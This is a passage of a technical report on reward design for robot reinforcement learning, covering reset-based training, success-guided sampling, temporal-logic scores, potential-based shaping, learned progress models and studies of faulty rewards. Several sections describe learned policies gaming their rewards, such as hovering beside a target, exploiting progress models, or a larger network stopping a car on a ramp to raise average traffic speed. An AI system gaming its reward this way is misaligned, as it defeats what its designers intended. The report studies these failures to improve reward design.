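The value function propagates the completion signal backwards to earlier states, as it does along a demonstration. Once states near the goal have a high value, an action that leads to one of them also gets a high estimated value, even if the episode ends before the robot completes the task.

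Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, apply this on a large scale in a system called OmniReset. It prepares four kinds of starting state in a simulator:

- **Reaching.** The object lies somewhere on the table and the gripper is anywhere in the workspace.
- **Near the object.** The gripper is at or close to one of 1,000 computed grasp points, either open or closed.
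- **Stable grasp.** The gripper holds the object in the air.
- **Near the goal.** The object is almost in its final position, with the gripper touching it or nearly so.

To create the last kind, OmniReset puts the object in its finished position and applies small random forces to knock it loose. For a peg in a hole, this produces starts at many depths. During training, OmniReset draws at random from all four kinds of start, and the robot still learns the task backwards, succeeding first from the starts near the goal. This requires thousands of simulated copies. Yin and colleagues suggest that with smaller batches, the many failures from difficult starts can make the policy forget what it has already learned.

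The designer has to name the object, describe its goal positions and mark out the workspace. OmniReset does not rely on a pure completion signal, however. Its reward is

$$r = r_{\text{success}} + 0.1\,c_{\text{reach}} + 0.1\,c_{\text{goal}} - \text{penalties},$$

where $r_{\text{success}}$ is 1 when the object is in place and 0 otherwise, $c_{\text{reach}}$ measures how close the gripper is to the object, and $c_{\text{goal}}$ measures how close the object is to its goal position and orientation. Both closeness terms lie between 0 and 1, so together they can add at most 0.2 per step. The penalties cover large or abrupt movements and unsafe states. The formula is dense but generic, with the same weights for every task. Yin and colleagues report that moderate changes to the weights make little difference and that the range of starting states matters far more.

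In simulation, the policies inserted a peg in 95% of attempts, screwed on a table leg in 94% and fitted a drawer in 90%. Three rival methods had 100 demonstrations per task but struggled when the objects could start anywhere in a wide area. The robot also found its own techniques, pressing the table leg against the table to get a better grip, and flipping the drawer over and pushing it into place without grasping it firmly. Camera-based versions of the policies succeeded on a real arm in 85% of attempts with the peg, 56% with the leg and 15% with the drawer.

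Part of this success in simulation came from unrealistically high friction. OmniReset gave the gripper pads a friction coefficient of 100, so objects stayed in place even in physically implausible grips. *A Balanced Data Diet* (2026), a follow-up study, reduced the coefficient to 2 to make the grips more realistic. Training from scratch was unstable at 1.5 or below.

Choosing starting states also requires some understanding of the task. *Combining Constrained Sampling and Reinforcement Learning for Manipulation* (2026) tested random starting states on a task where a robot arm has to handle a sphere. They worked badly, presumably because the sphere is unlikely to be held still between the robot's limbs in a random state. Starting states that satisfied such contact constraints worked much better. All these methods also need a simulator that can place the robot and its objects in any state,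 because setting up thousands of starting states by hand, such as half-inserted pegs, is impractical.

### Choosing which starts to practise

Drawing starts at random wastes practice. The robot learns little from a start it always completes, and little from one it never does. *A Balanced Data Diet* therefore introduces success-guided sampling, which keeps track of the last 100 outcomes from each start and calculates the success rate $p$. For assembly tasks, it gives each start the weight

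$$w = \sqrt{p(1-p)},$$

plus a tiny constant. The sampler then softens the differences by taking the square root of the weight, so it draws starts in proportion to $(p(1-p))^{1/4}$:

| Recent success rate | Weight | How often the sampler draws the start, relative to $p = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0995 | 45% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.99 | 0.0995 | 45% |

Because of the constant, a start with no recent successes still comes up about 14% as often as one with a success rate of a half, so its recent success rate can rise if the robot becomes able to complete the task from there. The preference is mild, but it has a large effect when most starts are useless. Suppose the robot never succeeds from 90% of the starts and succeeds half the time from the other 10%. Success-guided sampling spends about 44% of the robot's practice on the useful starts, compared with 10% for random sampling.

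The rewards in these experiments are closer to a pure completion signal than OmniReset's. An assembly robot receives 100 for success and small penalties for unsafe states and large or jerky movements, but nothing for getting closer to the goal. With about a million simulated copies, a Franka arm learned to screw a nut onto a bolt with 70% success, compared with 6% when starting states were sampled randomly. On a different arm, the success rates were 90% and 49%. The two methods did about equally well on five simpler insertion tasks. In a separate test with a rod and a hole, random sampling failed with 32,000 copies but reached about 98% success with 256,000, so more computing power can sometimes replace a better choice of starting states.

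The sampler also helped a four-legged robot cross 13 kinds of difficult terrain, with a success rate of 73%, compared with 54% for the best alternative at the same scale. For walking, the researchers used a different weight, which peaks at a success rate of 66% and falls off much more steeply on either side. The walking reward depended mostly on success or failure but included small terms for posture, effort and contact.

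Success-guided sampling cannot create useful starting states, so it relies on methods such as OmniReset to supply them. When the researchers removed the starting states near the goal from the rod task, the robot learned nothing. The designer also has to define success correctly. One version of the nut task counted as complete only if the nut was a particular way up, even though the nut was symmetrical, and the robot kept dropping the nut onto the bolt to flip it. After the researchers removed this requirement and changed the size of the robot's movements, the robot learned to complete the task.

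On a real arm, camera-based versions of the policies meshed a gear in 94% of attempts, inserted the rod in 61% and assembled the nut and bolt in 37.5%. All three had exceeded 89% in simulation, so the remaining problem was the difference between the simulator and reality.

### Grading failures with a formal specification

Some tasks depend on order and timing. A drone might have to hover in one place, reach another within two seconds and then return home. In *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals*, Zheng, Vasile and colleagues (2026) write such requirements in *signal temporal logic*, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The specification defines success and assigns each attempt a *robustness* score, which is positive if the attempt satisfies the specification and negative if it does not.

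Suppose a drone must at some point come within 0.5 metres of a target and must always stay at least 1 metre above the floor. "Eventually" takes the best moment of the flight, "always" takes the worst, and "and" takes the lower of the two results:

$$\rho = \min\left(0.5 - d_{\min},\; h_{\min} - 1\right),$$

where $d_{\min}$ is the drone's smallest distance from the target and $h_{\min}$ is its lowest height. A flight that gets within 0.8 metres and never drops below 1.2 metres scores −0.3. One that gets within 0.6 metres at the same height scores −0.1. Both fail, but the score shows which came closer to success.

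This signal is no longer sparse, but it differs from the usual dense cost. It scores the whole attempt at once, and the drone cannot make up for flying too low by getting closer to the target. Hovering near the target earns nothing extra, because only the closest approach counts. The designer still has to choose the measurements and their units, but not weights. If a specification combines metres with degrees, the units affect which requirement scores lowest and therefore what the robot tries to improve.

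Zheng and colleagues' method calculates how a small change in each action would alter the score, using a smooth approximation of the minimum and maximum. It trains 64 policies at once. Policies that behave alike share their improvements, while a repulsive term pushes them to behave differently. The researchers compared it with three algorithms trained on dense rewards, which they had developed for each task with the coding assistant Codex. PPO and SAC are standard learning algorithms, and TD-MPC2 learns a model and plans with it. The success rates are averages over six training runs:

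| Task | Temporal logic | PPO | SAC | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone: visit places in order | 87.7% | 0% | 0% | 0.02% |
| Drone: respond to a random cue | 71.9% | 14.0% | 19.5% | 74.3% |
| Drone: hit a ball into a target | 11.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Drone: remove two of five pillars | 5.4% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |
| Arm: respond to a random cue | 99.98% | 83.3% | 25.0% | 96.7% |
| Arm: hit a ball into a target | 35.8% | 0% | 6.7% | 0.3% |

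The specification explains only part of the difference. When Zheng and colleagues gave their own optimiser a dense reward, it succeeded in 45% of attempts at visiting places in order, a task the three other algorithms had almost never completed. With the specification but one policy instead of 64, the success rate on that task was zero. The dense rewards were also largely machine-written, so a careful human designer might have done better. Still, the optimiser did better with the specification than with the dense reward on all three tasks where the researchers compared them, including hitting the ball, which it never managed with the dense reward.

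The method needs a differentiable physics simulator, and contact is hard to model in one. On a real drone, a policy retrained for the hardware responded correctly to the random cue in 37 of 60 trials. The ball-hitting policy touched the ball in a third of its 60 trials but sent it into the target only twice, and the drone crashed after one of those hits.

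## Dense signals derived from the task or learned from data

A hand-written dense cost gives a robot feedback at every step and also determines which behaviour scores best. Some researchers want to keep the feedback but let the task's own reward, usually a completion signal, determine the best behaviour. They either add a term to the reward whose mathematical form prevents it from changing the best behaviour, or use recorded attempts to train a model that scores each step.

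### Potential-based shaping

The designer chooses a function Φ, called the *potential*, that gives every state a number. The number is usually higher in states closer to the goal, so minus the distance would do. Whenever the robot moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives the task's own reward plus

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding this term leaves the optimal policies unchanged, whatever potential the designer chooses. To see why, add up the extra rewards over an episode of three steps, discounting each one as the learner does:

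$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big) + \gamma^2\big(\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)\big) = \gamma^3\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_0).$$

The robot gains $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ when it reaches $s_1$ and loses the same amount when it leaves, and likewise for $s_2$. Over $T$ steps, the sum is $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$. If the final state has a potential of 0, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The robot doesn't choose its starting state, so every policy's return from that state shifts by the same amount and the policies keep their order. If actions have random results, this holds for every path the robot might take, and therefore for the average.

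Without a discount, the extra rewards along a path that returns to its starting point add up to $\Phi(s)-\Phi(s)=0$, so a bicycle gains nothing by riding in circles. With a discount, the extra rewards on a single lap may not add up to zero, but the total over the whole episode is still $-\Phi(s_0)$ however many laps the bicycle makes, so circling only delays the task reward.

The potential must be 0 in every state where an episode can end, including crashes. Suppose it is 0 at the goal but 5 for a crash beside the goal. If the robot starts where the potential is 0, there is no discount, and success earns 1, the robot gets a total of 1 for reaching the goal and 5 for crashing. Setting the crash potential to 0 cancels the 5 the robot collected on the way, so crashing earns a total of 0. The potential must also be 0 when a time limit ends the episode, unless the learning algorithm treats the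 limit as an interruption and estimates the return that would have followed. For tasks that never end, a discount below 1 shrinks the last potential term to zero, provided the potential is bounded.

### A near miss: forgetting the discount

A designer who rewards progress by the metre will probably write $d - d'$, the distance before the step minus the distance after it. Potential-based shaping with $\Phi = -d$ uses a similar term, $d - \gamma d'$. Under $d - d'$ with a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that retreats one metre immediately loses 1. If it regains the metre 50 steps later, the discounted reward is 1 × 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.605. The detour therefore reduces its discounted return by about 0.395, even though the robot is back where it was.

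The correct term adds an extra $(1-\gamma)d'$ to the reward at every step, which here is 0.01 per metre of distance. Over the 50 steps that the robot spends one metre further away, these additions sum to 0.395 after discounting, which exactly cancels the loss.

The missing discount can change which behaviour is best. For example, suppose a robot is 1 metre from its goal, behind a long fence. To get round, it has to move 9 metres further away over 90 steps, then cover 10 metres to the goal over 100 steps, where it earns a completion reward of 10. With $d - d'$, the retreat contributes −5.95, the approach contributes 2.57 and the completion reward is worth 1.50 after discounting. The total is about −1.9, so standing still is better because it scores 0. With the correct term, shaping adds 1 to both choices, and going round scores 1.50 more than standing still.

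### What the theorem does not promise

The theorem guarantees that the optimal policy stays the same, but not that the robot will find it. The wall described earlier, with the goal 1 metre away on the other side, still traps a robot whose potential is minus the straight-line distance to the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, the robot earns 0.01 for each step that it stays at the wall and −0.04 for its first 5 cm step away. Going round the wall is the best policy, but a learner that improves by small changes is rewarded for staying.

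A better potential removes the trap. The ideal one is the best return available from each state. With this potential, the best action scores 0 on average and every other action scores less, so a robot could act perfectly by looking only one step ahead. But writing down this function would require having already solved the task. Practical potentials are guesses, and bad ones can slow learning, as very inaccurate hints did in Gupta and colleagues' mazes. The theorem also means that any mistakes in the task's own reward remain.

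### Turning outcomes into step rewards

A potential still needs an author. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, obtain step rewards from the robot's own record of successes and failures instead. They sort past episodes by outcome and compare how often each action in each state occurs in the two groups. At step $h$, the robot receives

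$$r_h(s,a) = r^{\text{out}}(s) + \lambda\,\text{clip}_\beta\!\left(\log\frac{w_h^+(s,a)}{w_h^-(s,a)}\right),$$

where $r^{\text{out}}$ is 1 on completion and 0 otherwise, and $w^+$ and $w^-$ are the frequencies among successes and failures. The clip keeps the logarithm between $-\beta$ and $\beta$.

Suppose the robot approached a bowl from the left in 40% of its successes and 10% of its failures. The ratio is 4, and its natural logarithm is about 1.39. The weight λ was 0.05 in the main simulated tests, so this approach would add about 0.07 to the reward. If the percentages were reversed, it would subtract about 0.07.

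Camera images almost never repeat exactly, so counting does not work on a real robot. Tsao and colleagues train a classifier to estimate the probability $f$ that a step came from a success. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of examples from both groups, $f/(1-f)$ estimates the ratio of the frequencies. A probability of 0.8, for example, gives a ratio of 4. After each episode, the algorithm adds the attempt to the appropriate group. It regularly retrains the classifier and updates the policy with the new rewards.

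Tsao and colleagues prove that any policy that maximises this reward also maximises the probability of success, for any positive λ and β. The proof assumes that an action in a given state always has the same result. Once the robot reaches a state from which it can no longer finish in time, every remaining step earns the lowest possible extra reward, $-\lambda\beta$, because no successful trajectory can have passed through that state. If the robot can still finish, it earns at least $-\lambda\beta$ on each step and another 1 when it succeeds. Losing the chance of success therefore always lowers the return.

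When outcomes are random, a single lucky success can make a risky action look good, so the proof no longer holds. The guarantee also covers only success, not speed. The theorem's completion reward has no discount, so fast and slow successes earn the same amount, and the extra reward decides between them partly by how familiar the route is. A faster route that the robot has never tried gets the lowest extra reward at every step until the robot reaches the goal, though a classifier may score the route higher if it resembles a successful one.

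Most of the experiments fine-tuned policies trained on demonstrations. On 16 simulated kitchen tasks, the starting policies succeeded between 1% and 55% of the time. The new reward raised average success above 80% in each of three kitchens, and the policies learned faster than with the completion reward alone. On three tasks of moving objects from a counter to a cabinet, policies trained with the new reward reached about 90% success, while the other rewards brought no improvement. With the new reward, the large pretrained model π0 reached 90% success on four tasks in about half as many steps as with the completion reward.

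The researchers also trained a real WidowX arm to put toy corn in a pot, open a drawer and cover a knife with a cloth. A person marked each success. The arm exceeded 80% success on each task after 1 to 1.5 hours of training. With the completion reward alone, it did not improve on the first two tasks. Real objects do not move in the perfectly repeatable way that the proof assumes, so the method can work outside those conditions.

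The benefit seems to come both from adding new successes to the positive examples and from penalizing resemblance to failures. A version that never added new successes did worse in the kitchen tests, and in a separate test on a simulated can, training was slower when the researchers mixed successful attempts into the failures. But when the robot started from scratch with 200 demonstrations, the method did no better than GAIL, an older imitation method that rewards resemblance to demonstrations and ignores outcomes.

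The classifier has no positive examples until the policy succeeds at least once, and the method cannot supply that first success. Training began with 20 attempts by the starting policy. A policy that succeeds 1% of the time has only an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts.

### Using a dense reward and then dropping it

Another approach uses a flawed dense reward early in training, when any guidance helps, and removes it before it can determine the final behaviour. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2020) call their version Dense2Sparse in *Balance Between Efficient and Effective Learning*. The robot learns from a dense reward for a fixed number of episodes, then from a reward based only on completing the task.

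They tested it on a simulated arm that had to touch a block. A neural network estimated the block's position from a single camera, with an average error of 1.4 cm. When the gripper was more than 3 cm from the block, the dense reward was $1-\tanh(10d)$, with the distance $d$ in metres. At a true distance of 5 cm, the arm should receive 0.54, but if the network overestimates the distance by 1.4 cm, it receives 0.44. The completion reward, 1 for touching the block, does not depend on the estimate.

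The arm learned about as fast with Dense2Sparse as with the dense reward used throughout training, and its final score was about 10 points higher. With only the completion reward, it learned much more slowly and reached about 120 points. The researchers calculated these scores by applying the dense formula to the block's true position. Success rates differed little, at 95% with only the completion reward and 100% with the other two methods. This is modest support for the idea, since the switch slightly improved an arm that was already reliable on a simple task.

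How well the switch works depends largely on what the robot has already learned. If the dense reward has taught it to hover beside the target, it will receive 0 on every step until it completes the task by chance, though it is better placed to do so than an untrained robot.

A dense term can also fade gradually. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MVR*, add a visual term to the rewards for simulated humanoids and arms. Their starting point is a model that measures how well a picture matches a phrase such as "a robot running". If the reward uses single pictures, the robot can score well by holding whichever pose looks most like running. MVR therefore scores videos from several viewpoints, and from these learns how relevant each state $s$ is to the task. It compares this relevance, $f(s)$, with the relevance of states $s'$ from the best-matching videos so far:

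$$r^{\text{visual}}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\log \sigma\big(f(s)-f(s')\big)\big],$$

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The designers intend the term to vanish once the robot moves like the best videos. At an exact match, however, the formula gives the logarithm of ½, or −0.69, on every step. If episodes can end early, this constant penalty is a reason to end them.

### A dense teacher for a sparse student

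In Dense2Sparse, the robot carries over the habits it learned from the dense reward and has to unlearn the bad ones. Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *Driving Beyond Privilege*, transfer less of what was learned from the dense reward. They train one simulated car on a dense reward and use it to teach a second car that receives only a completion reward.

The teacher's reward for following a lane combines terms for distance from the lane centre, heading, speed and progress with penalties for stalling, crossing lane markings and colliding, and a bonus of 200 for reaching the goal. The teacher also learns a *world model* while learning to drive. This is a network that compresses the car's observations and predicts what will happen next. The student receives 1 if it reaches the goal without a collision and 0 otherwise. Training pulls the student's world model towards the teacher's, but the student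 never copies the teacher's actions or estimates of return. It learns to drive by training inside its own world model, with the completion reward as its only reward.

On lane-following routes that neither car had seen, the student's success rate was about 23% higher than the teacher's in relative terms. On unseen overtaking routes, it was up to 27 times higher, which is possible only if the teacher succeeded on fewer than 4% of attempts, so the figure mainly shows how badly the teacher coped with new roads. Khanzada and Kwon also report that students outperformed cars that learned from the completion reward without a teacher, which is better evidence that the teacher's world model helped. The tests were simple, with no traffic in the lane-following task and a single scripted car to overtake. The student benefited from the teacher's whole training run as well as its own.

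The dense reward still has some influence, because the teacher's world model had to predict it and learned from the places where the teacher chose to drive. A bad reward formula could therefore leave the student with a poor model of some situations, but it cannot make bad driving score well.

### How progress models work

All these methods either learn from attempts at the task itself or need a designer to write a formula for each new task. A *progress model* is meant to work across many tasks. It estimates how far a robot has got through a task, usually from video and a written instruction. The value function in RECAP similarly estimates how many steps remain before a box is assembled.

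The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why estimating progress is harder than detecting success. The same image can show different amounts of progress in different tasks, and sometimes within the same task. If the task is to put a cup in a drawer and close it, a closed drawer may mean that the robot has not started or that it has finished. Many models therefore use several recent frames, and some compare the situation before and after an action. Most models take the goal as a written instruction, although others use a picture of the finished result or a demonstration.

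The models' outputs also vary. Many models give a score for the current state, often between 0 and 1. VLAC, the critic mentioned at the start, predicts the change in progress between two images, which can be positive or negative. Other models only rank two attempts, so a further step has to turn the ranking into a reward.

The easiest way to label progress is by elapsed time. *ProgAgent* (Tan, Adineera and Kim, 2026) trains a model on expert videos with no record of the experts' actions. If a clip starts at frame 0 and reaches the goal at frame 150, frame 60 gets a label of 0.4. This assumes that experts make steady progress, so a pause counts as an advance. The videos also contain no failures, so the model may give a high score to a dropped cup. Tan and colleagues try to prevent this by training the model to give low, uncertain scores to the robot's own attempts.

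They then use the score as the potential, in the reward $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, and cite the theorem as a guarantee. But their training algorithm uses only this difference as the reward, so there is no completion reward to preserve. If the potential were 0 at the end, every policy from the same start would have the same return. Any preference the robot learns must therefore come from the potential that remains when the episode stops, which the theorem rules out. Retraining the model during practice also breaks the proof, because the robot may gain a different amount on entering a state than it loses on leaving.

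### Teaching a model what failure looks like

Robot datasets contain far more successes than failures, so developers have found ways to create examples of failure. RoboReward, released in 2026, makes them from successful attempts. *Dream2Reward* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes two of its techniques. One pairs a video with a different instruction, so that a video of a robot putting a cup in a sink becomes a failure to put it on a shelf. The other cuts a video short so that it shows only part of the task. RoboReward predicts progress in discrete levels and, according to *DenseReward* (Fang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), gives a single label to a whole attempt.

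Robometer, also from 2026, scores individual frames. It learns from progress labels and from comparisons between whole attempts, including poor ones. Comparisons help because it is often easier to judge which of two clumsy attempts went better than to decide whether one should score 0.4 or 0.5.

Fang and colleagues argue that cutting and relabelling successful attempts produces no examples of real collisions or slipping objects. They built a simulator pipeline that divides each task into reaching, grasping, lifting, moving and placing, then deliberately makes some attempts fail. It turns off collision avoidance to cause collisions, shifts the point where the gripper closes to cause missed grasps, and twists the gripper while moving the object to cause drops. Automatic checks discard attempts that do not fail as planned, such as those where a shifted grasp still holds the object.

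DenseReward is a model that reads the instruction, the current image and two earlier images, then outputs a progress score and a description of what is happening, such as a success or a particular kind of failure. Every frame in its data has a label between 0 and 1. The labels rise steadily in a successful attempt. In a failed one, they rise until the mistake and then fall, and they start rising again if the robot recovers. Only 255 of the 12,481 simulated attempts show a recovery. With data from three other collections, the training and test sets contain 26,579 attempts.

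The researchers compared each model's scores with the labels in their test data:

| Model | Average error, all test data | Average error, real-robot videos |
|---|---|---|
| DenseReward | 0.081 | 0.259 |
| RoboReward, larger version | 0.230 | 0.484 |
| Robometer | 0.366 | 0.521 |
| General vision-language model, no robot training | 0.289 | 0.532 |

This test favours DenseReward, which learned from labels made in the same way. Robometer did worse on the real videos than a model that always answers 0.5, whose average error could never exceed 0.5. Robometer may measure progress differently from these labels. In a separate test by the *Dream2Reward* team, it gave a random success a higher average score than a random failure 93% of the time. That test was fairly easy, though, since 200 of the 234 successes were human demonstrations and all 166 failures came from a robot policy. Removing failures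 from DenseReward's training data raised its error from 0.081 to 0.131.

*Dream2Reward* avoids manufactured failures altogether. From successful videos, it learns to predict how the scene should change over the next half second, then compares the prediction with what happens. The core of its score is

$$\cos(u,v)\times\exp\left(-\left|\log\frac{\lVert u\rVert}{\lVert v\rVert}\right|\right),$$

where $u$ is the actual change and $v$ the predicted one, both in the compressed form that an image network produces. A change in the right direction but half the expected size scores 0.5, while one of the right size in the opposite direction scores −1. An additional penalty for changes of the wrong size gives a motionless scene about −0.3. A progress score might stay high when a robot stalls just before the end, but this score falls.

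The researchers used it as the only reward for two simulated tasks, closing a drawer and closing a microwave, and the robot learned both almost perfectly. The robot learned neither task when the reward came from Robo-Dopamine, an existing progress model. On the microwave task, the policies that Robo-Dopamine scored highest succeeded in 0.5% of attempts.

### Adding a progress score to a success reward

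Other policies have learned to exploit Robometer and RoboReward, so it matters how a designer combines a progress score with the reward for success. If a robot hovers beside its target for 70 steps at a score of 0.9, the hovering earns 63 when the designer adds the score itself on every step, as in the earlier example, but nothing when she adds only the change in the score. The theorem applies if she adds the discounted change, the score is 0 at the end of every episode, the model stays fixed, and its score depends only on the state. The model's mistakes may then slow learning, but they cannot change which policy is best.

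Fang and colleagues add the score itself but keep it small. In simulation, their robot carries out five actions at a time and then receives

$$r = r^{\text{success}} + \frac{5}{T_{\max}}\,r^{\text{progress}},$$

where $T_{\max}$ is the maximum number of steps in an episode. If this is 500, the robot receives at most 0.01 after each group of actions, or 1 over the whole episode. A success earns at least 1, so without a discount no failure can beat it. But if success ends the episode, the formula may favour a slow success. A robot that finishes halfway through with an average score of 0.5 gets 1.25, while one that waits beside the target at 0.9 and finishes at the last moment can get almost 1.9.

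Experiments on a real arm instead used $r = -1 + r^{\text{progress}}$, without the −1 on the last step of a successful episode. Waiting at a score of 0.9 then gives a reward of −0.1 per step, so the robot has an incentive to finish. That incentive disappears if the model wrongly gives an unfinished task a score of 1.

The benefits were mixed. In simulation, Fang and colleagues fine-tuned π0 with and without the progress score, testing each version in 500 attempts at regular intervals. They describe the results with DenseReward as "competitive or improved", which is a weak claim for a model that required more than 26,000 labelled attempts. On the real arm, after 10 to 20 practice attempts, the progress score raised success at stacking cups from 60% to 80% and at putting a ball in a basket from 40% to 70%. Each figure comes from only ten trials. If the two ball policies were equally good, DenseReward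 would still lead by at least this much about 13% of the time by chance.

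## Whether more careful design removes the errors

Defenders of dense costs can point out that engineers rarely leave a bad one in place. Rudin and colleagues saw ANYmal dragging a leg and adjusted the weights until it walked acceptably. On this view, the failures described earlier are ordinary bugs that testing removes. Critics reply that repeated testing and adjustment creates new errors and misses others. The practice is common. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners of reinforcement learning and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward by trial and error.

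### Thirty designers and a very small world

Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people design a reward for a task called Hungry Thirsty, set on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. On each of 200 steps, a simulated creature can move, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty on every step. The true score is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry, so it has to keep going back to drink so that it can eat.

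A reward for this task assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 when the creature isn't hungry and 0 otherwise reproduces the true score, and all the available algorithms could learn from it.

The participants came from four US research universities. Most were doctoral students, and all had either worked with reinforcement learning in research or passed a course that covered it in depth. In a one-hour session, each chose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings, with a $10 bonus for the ten best results. Participants tried about four rewards each, and all but one added hints to the reward, although nobody needed to.

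Sixteen of the 30 final rewards were faulty, meaning that in at least one layout the best policy under the written reward did not get the best true score. Most of the faults appeared only in harder layouts. Twenty-five of the rewards were correct when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 were correct when the two were in opposite corners.

The main cause was a habit that 83% of the participants shared. They judged how good each state was and wrote down the judgement as a reward. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry only, −0.35 for being thirsty only and −1 for being both. These numbers look sensible one at a time, but the learner adds them up. Suppose the food is 9 steps from the water. The creature walks there, eats for 10 steps until it gets thirsty, and walks back:

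$$9 \times 0.3 + 10 \times 1 - 9 \times 1 = 3.7.$$

If the agent stays at the water and drinks for the same 28 steps, it earns 28 × 0.3 = 8.4. The best policy under this reward is to drink forever and never eat. Hovering beside a target also earns reward because rewards accumulate with each step. Only 30% of the participants mentioned this accumulation.

### Rewards that suit only one learner

Booth and colleagues also looked for *overfitting*. A reward is overfit if it works well with the algorithm and settings the designer used, but another reward works better across a wider range of learners. They first tested for this without participants, by training Q-learning on 5,196 rewards and ranking the rewards by the true score the learner collected during training. They then repeated this with a discount factor of 0.8 instead of 0.99. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where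 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Changing the learning rate gave a correlation of 0.11.

One reward gave 0.1 when the creature was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Over 2,000 training episodes, the creature spent about 94,000 steps without hunger when the discount factor was 0.8, but only about 13,000 when it was 0.99. The researchers repeated this comparison 1,000 times, so chance does not explain the difference. Some of the disagreement between the full rankings may be noise, because each reward's position came from only ten training runs.

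To test for overfitting, the researchers trained three standard algorithms on every reward each participant had tried. A participant counted as overfitting if an abandoned reward beat the final one by more than 20,000 hunger-free steps with at least one algorithm. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) overfit. One of them abandoned a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031.

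The 68% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. Training lasted a million steps, so the threshold was only 2% of the maximum, and each participant could cross it with any of three algorithms. The test also left out the algorithm the participant had chosen, so it does not show that the final reward was better even with that algorithm. Some participants may simply have picked a worse reward.

The study is weak evidence of how often robot engineers make mistakes. It used one task without a robot, and Booth and colleagues acknowledge that other tasks need testing. A robotics team also has more time than the participants' hour. The layout changed at random whenever a participant trained a new creature, so someone who trained three had about a 30% chance of never seeing food and water in opposite corners. More testing would have exposed some of the faults. But a robot's reward may have nine terms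 instead of four numbers, and its surroundings vary far more than the positions of food and water in a grid. The reasoning mistake is likely to carry over to robots because it concerns how rewards add up.

### Eight checks on rewards for driving

Self-driving cars are closer to the robots in this report. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of them closely, usually with help from their authors. They developed eight checks for reward functions. Failing any of the first four reveals a problem with the reward, while failing any of the others is a warning.

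| Check | Result for the driving papers |
|---|---|
| Does the reward contain hints that might change the best policy? | 13 of 19 clearly contained hints, such as a reward for staying near the lane centre. None of the 8 studied closely discussed a guarantee like that of potential-based shaping |
| Does it rank outcomes as people would? | 7 of 9 ranked a crash halfway through the trip above staying parked |
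| Does it tolerate too much risk? | All 9 did |
| Has the learner found a loophole? | No disastrous cases, but one racing car kept to the middle of the track instead of taking the best line |
| Does it omit something important, such as passenger comfort? | No count |
| Does it count the same outcome twice, such as repair costs within a collision penalty? | No count |
| Did the designers tune it by watching the learner? | All 8 whose authors described the process |
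| Does the paper leave out part of the task, such as the discount factor? | 9 of 10 did |

To check how much risk a reward function tolerates, suppose a successful trip scores 10, staying parked scores 0, and a crash halfway scores −90. A car that completes nine trips for every crash averages 0, the same as a parked car. If each trip is 10 km, that is one crash per 95 km, and any car that crashes less often scores better than a parked one. To require 500,000 km between crashes, the designer would have to set the crash penalty at about 500,000.

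Knox and colleagues compared these break-even rates with American accident statistics. Under even the strictest of the nine rewards, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver, by a rough estimate, and still outscore a parked car. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world safety is not a fair standard.

A very large crash penalty might teach a car that still drives badly never to move. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a competent policy, or raising the penalty to its true value as the car improves.

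The calculations ignore discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training, and they do not show that any trained car crashed because of its reward. They do help show what testing can miss. Knox and colleagues think trial and error may explain why they found no disastrous loopholes, since a designer would notice a car driving in circles and fix the reward. But trial and error still left seven rewards that favour crashing over parking, perhaps because nobody watching a car drive thinks to compare it with a parked one.

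Checking a reward function for errors takes work. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive automatic method for validating a driving reward, and describes searching for every unintended incentive by hand as impractical.

### When the learner gets stronger

A reward can also pass every test and fail later because the learner has improved. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine deliberately flawed rewards for four simulated settings: road traffic, COVID response, insulin treatment for diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained neural networks of different sizes on each reward and measured both the written reward and the true one. With five of the nine rewards, the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of those cases it fell suddenly, because the larger networks had switched to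 a different kind of behaviour.

In one traffic task, a car controlled by the policy has to join a busy highway. The true reward favours short journeys, but the written one measures the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, which raised the average because the many cars on the highway kept their speed, even though the stopped car made no progress. An engineer who tested this reward with a small network would have seen acceptable driving.

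Giving the policy finer control over acceleration also lowered the true reward in traffic. In Riverraid, longer training with one of the rewards first raised the true score and then lowered it. This is a particular problem for choosing rewards by trial and error if, as Knox and colleagues suspect, designers usually train longer with their final reward than with the candidates they tested.

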